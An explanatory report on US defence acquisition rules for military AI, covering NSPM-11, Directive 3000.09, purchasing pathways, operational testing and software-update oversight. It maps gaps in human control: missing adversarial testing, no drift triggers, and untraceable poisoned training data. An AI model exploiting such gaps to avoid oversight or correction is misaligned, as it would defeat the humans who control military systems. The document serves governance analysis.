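# Defence Procurement Rules and the Safety of Military AI

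## How can buying rules affect the safety of military AI?

Defence procurement rules are the laws, directives and contract terms under which armed forces buy their equipment. Before soldiers can use an AI system, somebody normally has to pay for it, test it and approve it, and at each step an official can demand evidence that it works. American officials call the whole sequence "acquisition". *Defense Acquisitions*, a guide written for Congress (Schwartz, 2014), uses the word for design, engineering, construction, testing, deployment, sustainment and disposal, as well as the purchase itself. The buyer is the Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*).

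### What counts as safe

For a buyer, a military AI system is safe when it does what its users intend, fails rarely and in limited ways, and stops when they want it to stop. Whether a use is lawful or wise is a separate question. A drone that hits exactly the vehicle its operator picked has worked safely in this sense, even if the vehicle was an ambulance and the order was a war crime. The Department of Defense also treats safety and legality separately. Under its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, lawyers review a weapon's legality and testers check its performance. The two do overlap in places, since the department's definition of an "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows.

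A system can count as safe and still cause harm. In the same directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the department says this does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never engaging targets. In practice, the people who sign the approval decide what is acceptable.

The current presidential vocabulary comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026 to speed up the use of AI in the military and intelligence agencies, under four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, NSM-25. Under the assurance pillar, agencies must see to it that the AI they adopt has four properties:

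- Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed".

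Reliability and robustness cover most of the first two parts of safety, and controllability covers the third. Steerability is harder to place because it concerns the system's internal workings, which the buyer of a commercial model may be unable to inspect. None of the four definitions sets a numerical threshold. If a drone correctly recognises tanks nine times in ten in clear weather, the buyer's written requirements determine whether it counts as reliable. The definitions therefore have little effect until an official turns them into a requirement, a test or a contract clause.

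### One drone, from stated need to software update

A small attack drone with software that recognises vehicles might start with troops who need to hit armour even when the enemy jams the radio link to the operator. One of the services, say the Army, turns this need into a requirement, which can specify what the drone must recognise, in what weather, and how often it may be wrong. For an expensive major weapon, senior military leaders must approve the requirement, the Secretary of Defense and the President then request the money, and Congress authorises and appropriates it, according to the National Academies' *Empowering the Defense Acquisition Workforce to Improve Mission Outcomes Using Data Science* (2021). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, complained in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that programmes must secure long-term funding before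 anyone knows what the military needs.

A programme manager then picks a purchasing route. DoD has six standard routes, called acquisition pathways, and a programme can combine several if its decision authority approves, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). For the largest programmes, an official called the milestone decision authority approves the acquisition strategy. A contracting officer signs the contract with the supplier. Responsibility for drones has been shifting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo creating a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems, Williams reported in July in *Under new management* (2026).

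The approval the drone needs before formal development depends on what it can do alone. If it can pick and attack a target after launch with no further human input, it is an autonomous weapon. With some exceptions, mostly for supervised defensive systems, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If an operator selects each target, the drone is semi-autonomous, and the ordinary acquisition officials decide without this senior review.

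Developmental testers look for faults and check the drone against its specification, and operational testers then have ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official who reports to both the Secretary and Congress, approves the operational test plans for major programmes and for any others the department has placed under the Director's oversight. The service that wants the drone arranges the tests for all other programmes.

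An autonomous drone goes through a second senior review before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research chief as a reviewer. The department counts any operational use as fielding, including the use of a prototype. After that, commanders decide when to use the drone, but they must stay within what its testing and approval covered.

Suppose the supplier of an already approved drone sends a new recognition model, trained on last month's footage. The service that owns the drone must watch for changes that call for more testing, and DOT&E can direct extra tests of any new behaviour. If the algorithms have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them, the drone needs both senior reviews again. The service first judges whether the change is that large, since it has to submit the system for review. If a service asks, a working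 group of Pentagon staff will advise on whether a weapon needs review.

### Three ways to act on safety

The bluntest tool is to withhold approval. In the best-known example, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. DOT&E's report on the test must also have reached the Secretary and the congressional defence committees, but it does not have to be favourable. The rule restricts production rather than first use. If the department sends a system into operation before the full production decision, the law requires only that DOT&E report "as soon as practicable" afterwards.

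This rule may not cover a small drone. The National Academies count a major weapon as expensive if it costs more than $3 billion in 2020 dollars. Large naval drones such as the MQ-25 and the MQ-4C Triton are among the costliest programmes that GAO reviews, but a cheap airframe with advanced software costs far less. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 matters more for such a drone because it has no price threshold, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

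Officials can also require evidence. They may still approve a poor system, but they and others will have the findings. For a major programme, DOT&E must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are "effective and suitable for combat". Congress receives the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but not edit it. The supplier's employees may not help to conduct the test unless the department also plans to have them operate, maintain or support the system in combat. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as the required operational test. The department is less strict about retesting software after a change. Directive 3000.09 favours automated tools, including simulation, for this whenever feasible.

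Approvals and evidence rules mainly affect officials, while a contract binds the supplier, who may have to meet a performance figure, hand over test data or give notice of changes. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Such a clause has mixed effects on safety, because it stops a supplier from quietly replacing the model that the testers passed, but also from switching off a model that it has come to think dangerous.

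No single AI clause applies across defence contracts, according to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), which lawyers at Bradley Arant Boult Cummings wrote for contractors. But a supplier that overstates a model's accuracy, or implies that it was validated in conditions where it wasn't, risks a case under an older law, the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government.

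### When the buyer can say no

A buyer has the most leverage before awarding a contract, while several firms are still competing for it. Afterwards, the government has spent money, the winner knows the system better than anyone else, and starting again with a rival means delay. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, described the United States as a large customer for a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The administration's remedy is to bring in several AI vendors quickly so that no single one becomes a choke point, which preserves some of the pre-award competition after award.

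The other good time to refuse the drone is just before fielding, when no unit relies on it yet and a refusal means delay and expense. Once crews have trained on it and commanders have planned around it, withdrawing it takes a weapon away from people who may be under fire, so an official needs a much stronger reason to do so.

At both moments, the buyer assumes that the product tested is the product that will be used. That is roughly true of a shell, but much less true of software that changes every few weeks. DoD is moving towards such software. In March 2025 Hegseth directed the services to prefer the software acquisition pathway for the software in weapon systems. GAO contrasts the old linear method, in which officials fix the requirements at the start, with an iterative one, in which a team fields a first usable version and keeps improving it. A retrained AI model may behave differently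 in situations that the earlier tests never covered, and it arrives after the points when the buyer could most easily refuse.

Contract law is unsettled on how to treat changes to an AI model. The Bradley lawyers say contracting officers now ask whether retraining, fine-tuning or a new version is a modification outside the contract's scope, an event that affects data rights, or software maintenance. The supplier can probably release maintenance updates routinely, whereas an out-of-scope modification lets the government renegotiate, though with a firm it already depends on.

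Software updates can introduce untested changes, but freezing the software would also prevent repairs. Before an autonomous weapon passes its second senior review, testing must have shown that the department can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The buyer could in principle assess the evidence for each update and decide whether to accept it, but only if it secured the right to inspect and reject updates while several firms were still competing.

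### Which rules are easiest to change

A safeguard's effectiveness also depends on how hard it is to remove. The kinds of rule below are listed roughly from hardest to easiest to change.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Operational testing before full production |
| Presidential memorandum | The President | NSPM-11 |
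| DoD directive or instruction | The Secretary or other senior Pentagon officials, after internal review | Directive 3000.09 |
| Secretary's memo | The Secretary | The 2025 memo overhauling acquisition |
| Contract clause | The contracting officer and the supplier, one contract at a time | A ban on unapproved model changes |

Statutes are durable, but Congress can amend them each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 changed the acquisition system's legal objectives to call for delivering capabilities "expeditiously". A president can end a memorandum more quickly. NSM-25 lasted less than two years before one sentence in NSPM-11 ended it, although Michael Horowitz, a former director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, found more continuity than change in the policy itself.

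A rule that is formally easy to change can still take a long time to change. The department first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary 90 days, until early September 2026, to update it again, but no replacement had appeared in public by early December. Changes by memo are faster. Hegseth renamed the entire Defense Acquisition System the "Warfighting Acquisition System" in a memo he unveiled in a speech (Covington, *From DAS to WAS*, 2025, a law firm's commentary). A year later, he issued a "corrected copy" of recently released guidance on buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

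Contract clauses are the least durable of these rules because an official can leave one out of the next contract. Once a clause is signed, though, changing it usually takes the supplier's agreement, and it may outlast the memo that prompted it. Congress can also require a clause, which a contracting officer could not then simply drop. For example, section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA requires DoD to write a security framework for AI and then amend its procurement regulations so that contractors have to comply.

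Higher-level rules limit lower-level ones but leave officials some discretion. Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command with its own acquisition powers, but creating a new unified combatant command requires a statute. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners plan to confer with Congress on those powers by 31 December 2026, and that if no legislation follows, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Secretary can delegate only powers that Congress has already granted, but can move many of those to a new office without further approval from Congress.

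Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised weapons-autonomy rules and the assurance requirements of NSPM-11 into statute, to turn them from a stated position into a commitment. Some senators have begun to move in that direction. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

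## Which purchasing route does an AI system take, and what checks come with it?

Four of the Department of Defense's six acquisition pathways matter for AI in combat or intelligence: major capability, middle tier, urgent capability and software. The other two cover services and business systems such as accounting software. Under the department's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), the programme manager proposes which of the department's own planning documents the programme will produce, and the decision authority approves or amends the list. Officials call this "tailoring in", so two programmes on the same pathway can require different paperwork. A programme can skip a document required by statute only if a statute allows it.

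### The four pathways

The major capability pathway is for complex equipment that the forces will keep for decades, such as ships and combat aircraft. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment decides whether the programmes that Pentagon leaders control directly can enter full development and then production. A service's acquisition chief usually decides for the others. The main test document is the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, and the under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental testing in it. Major programmes must also undergo the initial operational test under DOT&E.

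Congress created the middle tier in the NDAA for fiscal year 2016 to give programmes more speed and flexibility. One branch, rapid prototyping, gives a programme five years to field a prototype that it can demonstrate in an operational environment. The other, rapid fielding, is for proven technology and requires production to start within six months and fielding to finish within five years. The services approve most of these programmes themselves, but one that costs as much as a major programme needs the under secretary's written approval. The acquisition strategy for a larger programme normally contains a test strategy or an assessment of existing results. The pathway has no automatic equivalent of the initial operational test. This matters because a rapid prototype is also supposed to leave "residual operational capability", so troops may keep it and use it in combat.

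The urgent pathway is for needs that the forces must meet in less than two years. Designated officials approve the need, and the goal is to plan in a few weeks and develop and produce in months. A single solution may cost up to $525 million in research, development and testing, or $3.065 billion in procurement, in 2020 dollars. Testers usually quickly assess performance, safety and known limits. A full operational test can come later, if the department decides to keep the equipment.

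On the software pathway, a small team of developers, users and testers delivers working software in repeated releases. Before the main development work starts, the team must write a set of plans, including a Test Strategy, which the decision authority reviews. Lugo and Davis (2026) write in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that this document sets out how the team will show that the software is effective and suitable throughout its life. Operational evaluation is therefore repeated with the releases, and production does not wait for any single test.

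### Prototype agreements and commercial licences

An other transaction agreement is a type of contract that a programme on any of these pathways may use. It frees the two sides from most federal procurement rules, so they can negotiate their own terms on testing, data and payment. A specially authorised agreements officer signs it, and large prototype projects also need approval from higher officials. The only test documents and operational tests required are those that the parties write into the agreement or the pathway demands. If the government chose the firm competitively and the prototype succeeds, the government can usually award the firm the production work without a new competition. The government's leverage from competition may therefore end with the prototype agreement.

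A commercial purchase can be simpler still. A contracting officer buys an existing product or licence, sometimes through a commercial solutions opening, in which firms propose products to solve a stated problem. Since March 2025, these openings and other transaction agreements have been the default on the software pathway. Some commercial AI reaches users as a licence on a shared platform, such as GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI service. If nobody sets up an acquisition programme around the licence, there may be no master test plan or Test Strategy, and the main formal check is the cybersecurity authorisation.

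### What the November 2025 overhaul changed

Hegseth's overhaul renamed the acquisition system but left its six pathways in place. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers, still showed all six on its *Adaptive Acquisition Framework Pathways* page in June 2026. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported that the Secretary's memo called for the underlying policy to be updated within 150 days to delegate authority and consolidate milestones. That deadline was 6 April 2026. Two days later, the department changed its pathway instruction but kept the old title, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The Department of the Air Force had issued *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025), a supplement to the urgent-pathway instruction, a month after the overhaul.

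The people and committees around the pathways have changed more. In January 2026 the department replaced its process for setting military requirements. The services are handing programmes to "portfolio acquisition executives", who each control a group of related programmes; the U.S. Air Force redesignated its executives in July 2026. Edwards (2026) reported in *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* that the Army has also given these executives the decision on materiel release, its sign-off before equipment goes to troops. The same official can now be responsible for both delivering a system quickly and declaring it ready.

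The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* moves middle-tier approvals down to "the lowest permissible levels". Advisory boards for middle-tier programmes meet only when a data system flags trouble with cost, schedule or performance. The strategy also returns test oversight to the services for most programmes. A buyer of AI in late 2026 therefore still uses the same routes, but fewer senior officials review each purchase.

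### Which programmes must complete an operational test

The statute on full-rate production applies to major weapon programmes. A programme counts as major if the Secretary designates it as such or if its estimated cost passes one of two thresholds. When DoD wrote the pathway instruction, these thresholds were the same as the two caps on an urgent purchase. At $20,000 a drone, the Army could order about 150,000 drones before reaching the procurement threshold.

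Splitting a programme between pathways does not bring it below the cost thresholds for major programmes, because the Department of Defense instruction applies them to the programme as a whole unless a statute permits otherwise. But Congress has made exceptions for the two fast pathways, so middle-tier and software programmes generally do not count as major programmes even when they cost as much. The legal bar on full-rate production is hard to waive for the programmes it covers, but officials can influence whether a programme is covered by choosing its pathway.

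Programmes outside the statutory definition may still get independent oversight, because the Director can add them to DOT&E's list. The department's 2020 test instruction listed several reasons for doing so, including strong interest from Congress and a weapon's importance to a critical combat mission. Cheap drones, most decision-support software, prototypes and commercial licences will often be below the cost threshold and off the list. The military service buying them then decides how much operational testing to do.

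### The cybersecurity authorisation

Software also needs an authorisation to operate before it can run on a military network. An authorising official reviews the system's security controls and known weaknesses, then accepts or refuses the risk of running it. This official is separate from the programme manager and the operational testers, and looks mainly for ways an enemy could break in, tamper with the system or steal data, so a model that regularly mistakes buses for tanks could still be authorised.

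*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) puts the usual wait for authorisation at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. In the Army, authorisation on an office network also does not carry over to a device in the field, so each setting needs its own assessment. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, but the existing process is too slow for that.

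One remedy is continuous authorisation, in which the official approves the development process and its monitoring, so that each release does not have to go through authorisation again. An instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, requires the automated pipelines that build and deliver software to be authorised and monitored. It applies to software of any dollar value, inside or outside a formal acquisition programme (Vance, 2026, *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*), so it may be the hardest check to avoid when buying AI.

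Courtney sees a gap between this security work and operational testing. Testers can show that a model copes with unfamiliar inputs without trying inputs an enemy has designed to fool it, and he found no rule that made such adversarial testing a formal stage of evaluating an AI model. A system could therefore satisfy both sets of officials and still be easy to deceive.

### The same software bought three ways

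Suppose a firm sells a model that identifies armoured vehicles in drone video. It works well on summer footage, but it mistakes snow-covered farm machinery for tanks. The Army could buy the model as part of a new multibillion-dollar combat vehicle, as a separate program through the software pathway, or as a middle-tier prototype under an other transaction agreement.

| Check | Part of a major weapon | Software pathway | Prototype agreement, middle tier |
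|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Milestone decision authority, at each major stage | Decision authority, before development and as the programme proceeds | Service officials, plus the under secretary above the major-programme cost threshold |
| Main test document | Test and Evaluation Master Plan | Test Strategy | Test strategy, as tailored, plus the terms of the agreement |
| Operational test | Mandatory before full-rate production | Repeated evaluation, with no statutory production gate | Demonstration in an operational environment |
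| DOT&E's role | Approves the operational test plan and reports to Congress | Only if the programme is on the oversight list | Only if the programme is on the oversight list |
| Authorisation to operate | Yes | Yes, possibly continuous | Yes, sometimes for testing only |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | If the weapon selects and engages targets itself | If the software gives a weapon that ability | If the prototype has that ability |

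An outsider is most likely to notice the snow problem with the combat vehicle, since DOT&E can refuse a test plan that has no winter trials. But the law doesn't specify the weather for tests, and a plan can still miss the problem. On the software pathway, catching the fault before release depends on whether the Test Strategy includes snow. If it doesn't, users may find the fault in the first winter, though the team is set up to release a fix quickly. The prototype could pass a demonstration in June, without snow, and still be with a unit in January.

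A major weapon's software may also go through the software pathway and then feed into the larger programme. The finished weapon must still complete its operational test before full-rate production. If the firm retrains the model two years later, this legal requirement does not apply again.

### Gaps in the software pathway

Lugo and Davis, both at Purdue University, examined whether a programme office could work out what to do about an AI system from the rules for the software pathway. They had no access to real programmes, so they invented two. One is a targeting aid that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator, often in places with poor communications. The other is ordinary flight-planning software that calculates fuel-efficient routes. They followed both through the planning phase and rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit,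 partial or absent. Guidance counted as explicit only if it included something an office could act on directly, such as a mandate, an assigned role or a decision trigger.

The existing rules were generally adequate for the flight planner on all five concerns. For the targeting aid, only testing rated as explicit. The other four rated as partial:

- On data, the rules tell the office to protect its data and negotiate rights to it. They set no minimum standard for recording where training data came from, checking its labels or tracking its versions, and without those records the office may be unable to retrain the model later.
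- On cybersecurity, the general rules are strong, but no document has to link each release to the datasets, training settings and model weights behind it. After a targeting failure, investigators might not be able to tell poisoned training data from a software attack.
- On upkeep, the office has to plan for monitoring and updates, but no rule says how far performance may drift before somebody must retrain or reapprove the model. A large change to the model could go through as a routine update.
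- On human oversight, the department has published plenty of principles. The pathway has no fixed point at which an official checks that the operator can actually override the system.

Even the good rating for testing needs a qualification, because the core instructions contain little about software whose behaviour varies with conditions. The useful detail is in supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. A team that misses this guidance could write an ordinary software test plan. The rating for upkeep may be too generous. Lugo and Davis give credit for a White House budget office memo on monitoring AI after purchase, but that memo exempts national security systems, a category that normally includes weapons.

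The co-author with experience of defence acquisition made all the ratings alone, so the study doesn't show how another expert would have rated the same rules. The documents date from November 2025 or earlier. The study is good evidence of what those documents left out, but it can't show how often competent programme offices fill the gaps themselves.

DoD's current instruction divides the software pathway into branches for applications and for software embedded in equipment. Lugo and Davis propose adding an "AI-supporting sub-path". Programmes on it would have to attach an AI data annex to their data strategy and define in advance what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and reauthorisation. They would also record which data produced which model weights, and officials would review human oversight at set points. For the vehicle recogniser, a data annex could have shown that the training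 set contained no snow. Each programme would still decide how accurate its model should be in snow.

The September 2026 software instruction deals with some of this. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that officials must now verify an AI system's performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them continuously in use. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". That wording suits code-writing AI tools more than a recognition model inside a weapon, so it may not close the traceability gap. Each part of the department still sets the risk requirements for its own uses.

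### Missing guidance and three separate services

The shortage of guidance predates the current push for speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that DoD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no timeline for producing it. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no formal guidance of their own. GAO asked 13 private companies how they buy AI. Crowell's *Watchdog Says DoD Needs Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance* notes that GAO drew 31 factors to consider from their answers, grouped under headings such as understanding the need and testing proposed solutions. GAO recommended that DoD write guidance first and that each service then adapt it. The department and all three services agreed.

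DoD has made slow progress on the guidance. It had already paused work when it created CDAO in late 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies, says GAO* (2023). The office's deputy chief, Margaret Palmieri, later doubted that the department needed such guidance, saying in GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Rethinks Adopting Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance* that her office did not want to over-centralise such a large and varied department. DoD nevertheless told GAO that it would publish an instruction by September 2024. In April 2026 GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, though its progress notes were about two years old.

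Palmieri had a reasonable point, since a chatbot for drafting memos and a targeting model do not need the same purchasing rules. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, compares what the decentralised approach has produced across the services. He considers the Navy perhaps the most mature adopter, with its own software factory and a task force that experiments with commercial drone boats, but it built these around naval warfare and other services can't easily reuse them. The Air Force has the most structured method, an AI buying guidebook written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Because the guidebook is informal, Air Force programme offices follow it inconsistently. The Army tends to buy AI as a component of a particular vehicle or aircraft, so separate offices may develop similar software that doesn't work together.

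The military services do not readily reuse each other's test evidence. In Courtney's example, the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers do not have to accept the Air Force's results, or even read them. Some repetition is good for safety, because ships and aircraft differ and a second team may catch what the first one missed. But much of the difference between the services' tests comes from each service setting its own rules on sample sizes, statistical methods and acceptable risk, which have little to do with the machine being tested.

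Courtney proposes replacing this with a joint three-tier system. Low-risk office software would get an automated check within 72 hours. Mission-support tools, such as maintenance software, would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's evidence. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would go through the full process under a joint authority. He concedes that the services would probably resist giving up control of certification, and he doesn't estimate the cost. His paper relies on published documents and has no data on how programmes turned out, so its evidence for the gaps is stronger than its evidence for his remedy.

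Since 2023 the department has produced more guidance on testing AI than on buying it. DOT&E issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems in 2024, and a guidebook on developmental testing of AI followed in February 2025. In the 2026 NDAA, Congress told the Secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models that includes performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The framework is due in June 2027.

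## What does Directive 3000.09 require?

The gaps in the purchasing pathways matter less for weapons than for other software, at least on paper. Directive 3000.09 sets testing and design requirements for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, "regardless of acquisition pathway", so a service cannot avoid them by buying a cheap drone as a prototype. Some of these weapons also need the senior review. The January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

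### Who picks the target

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A drone that takes off, plans its route and dodges interceptors by itself is not an autonomous weapon if it waits for a person to choose what it hits. A weapon can qualify without any machine learning, as Gregory Allen pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

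Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. These weapons still count as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous because they can choose and attack a target without any action by the operator.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, control when the weapon fires and guide it to them. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, if crews use tactics that make it likely that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

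A "specific target group" is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a whole model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon after the six tanks on a certain road has selected a target group, but if the operator sends it after any tank of a given model, the weapon selects the targets.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Some modern drones fit both definitions, and the department's flow chart classifies them by intended use.

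### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Designers must build all of these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Even senior officers have taken this to mean that a person must approve each attack, though there was no such rule. Allen cites Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office and said in 2021 that department policy required him to have a human authorise the engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, took a similar position that year on lethal force against people, which he thought was "well within our current policies". Pelini's error was especially unfortunate because the directive expressly exempted the kind of defensive autonomy he was discussing from senior review.

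The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that switches on its seeker after launch, finds an aircraft with a computer-vision algorithm and destroys it. Nobody can call the missile back, but a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched it, so people made the judgment before the machine chose its target. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to a future drone aircraft sent to hunt enemy bombers in a war zone. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which would meet a much wider range of situations and would probably need closer oversight and a narrower mission.

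The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the directive as requiring a person to assess the operational environment and decide to deploy a weapon that can then operate autonomously. The required judgment is therefore about whether, where, when and how to deploy the weapon.

No fixed level of judgment counts as "appropriate". A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called the word "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. That criticism of the phrase is fair, because it would be hard for any weapon to fail a test based on the phrase alone. The narrower requirements around the standard provide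 most of its practical content. They give a commander definite things to judge, such as what area a weapon will search, for how long, and what it will do if it finds nothing.

### The decision tree

A programme office first has to ask whether it is dealing with a weapon system that the directive covers, since unarmed drones, cyber weapons, mines and several other categories fall outside. It then asks whether the weapon can select and engage targets by itself in any mode that the military intends to use. If not, the weapon is semi-autonomous and goes through ordinary acquisition approval. If so, it needs the senior review unless an earlier senior approval already covers it or it fits one of these exemptions:

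- Operator-supervised weapons may defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that are sudden or massive enough to overwhelm the defenders.
- Operator-supervised weapons may defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.
- Autonomous weapons may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack.

All three exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. An autonomous weapon meant to attack people with lethal force therefore always needs senior review, though the directive does not ban it.

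A weapon with no exemption goes through both senior reviews. Three officials must approve it at each review, and any of them can veto it. The acquisition chief replaces the research chief for the second review.

In a major programme, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. In other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Research, early prototypes and experiments before that point need no senior approval. A middle-tier programme may have no phase that closely matches this description, so the date of its first review is open to interpretation. The timing of the second review is clearer because any operational use counts as fielding.

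The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's purchasing guidance requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review. Programmes should do this before formal development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition pathway they use.

### What the reviewers must verify

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it, given how the military plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
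| Time and place | The design keeps engagements within the intended time, area and other limits | No separate finding |
| Ability to terminate | If it cannot stay within those limits, the weapon ends the engagement or asks the operator | Trained operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate finding |
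| Tampering and failure | The design includes safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures | Those measures are in place, and somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that fixes can be made quickly |
| Training | No separate finding | Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it |
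| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For a weapon with AI, the reviewers also check that it is consistent with the department's five ethical principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Horowitz's missile is hard to reconcile with this principle because nobody can overrule it in flight. The department could perhaps satisfy the principle by grounding the remaining missiles after one behaved in unintended ways, but the directive does not specify whether that would be enough.

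The directive sets no numerical standard for any of the findings. Testing must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could kill many civilians should face harder tests than one that could destroy a radar. The research chief is meant to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

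The list for the second review also omits whether the weapon stays within its time and area limits and whether it accounts for risks to bystanders, both of which are on the first list. A design can change between the two reviews. Tests under the general testing duty should reveal a finished weapon that fails on either point, but the officials who sign the final approval have no separate item on their list for checking this.

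### The waiver and the working group

Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for an urgent-need waiver. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers, but the department must now notify Congress of each one.

A waiver covers the two approvals and the findings behind them. A service with a waiver must still test its weapon and have lawyers review it, because those duties are in other parts of the directive. But the directive does not require any official from outside the service to agree that the tests were good enough.

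The 2023 version also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to prepare the reviews. A chair assigned by the under secretary for policy leads staff from the acquisition and research offices, the general counsel, CDAO, DOT&E and four parts of the Joint Staff. Contractors cannot be members. The group advises the three approving officials but has no vote. A service that is unsure about its weapon does not have to consult the group.

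### Testing duties that apply without a senior review

Semi-autonomous and exempt weapons make up most of what the armed forces buy in this field, so the directive's testing section probably affects more weapons than the senior review does. The testing section applies whether or not a programme is on DOT&E's oversight list. Each weapon must go through developmental and operational testing in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unanticipated "emergent" behaviour. Cybersecurity testing must be repeated as the weapon develops. If the weapon contains AI, testers must also check that the AI meets its design requirements for robustness and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

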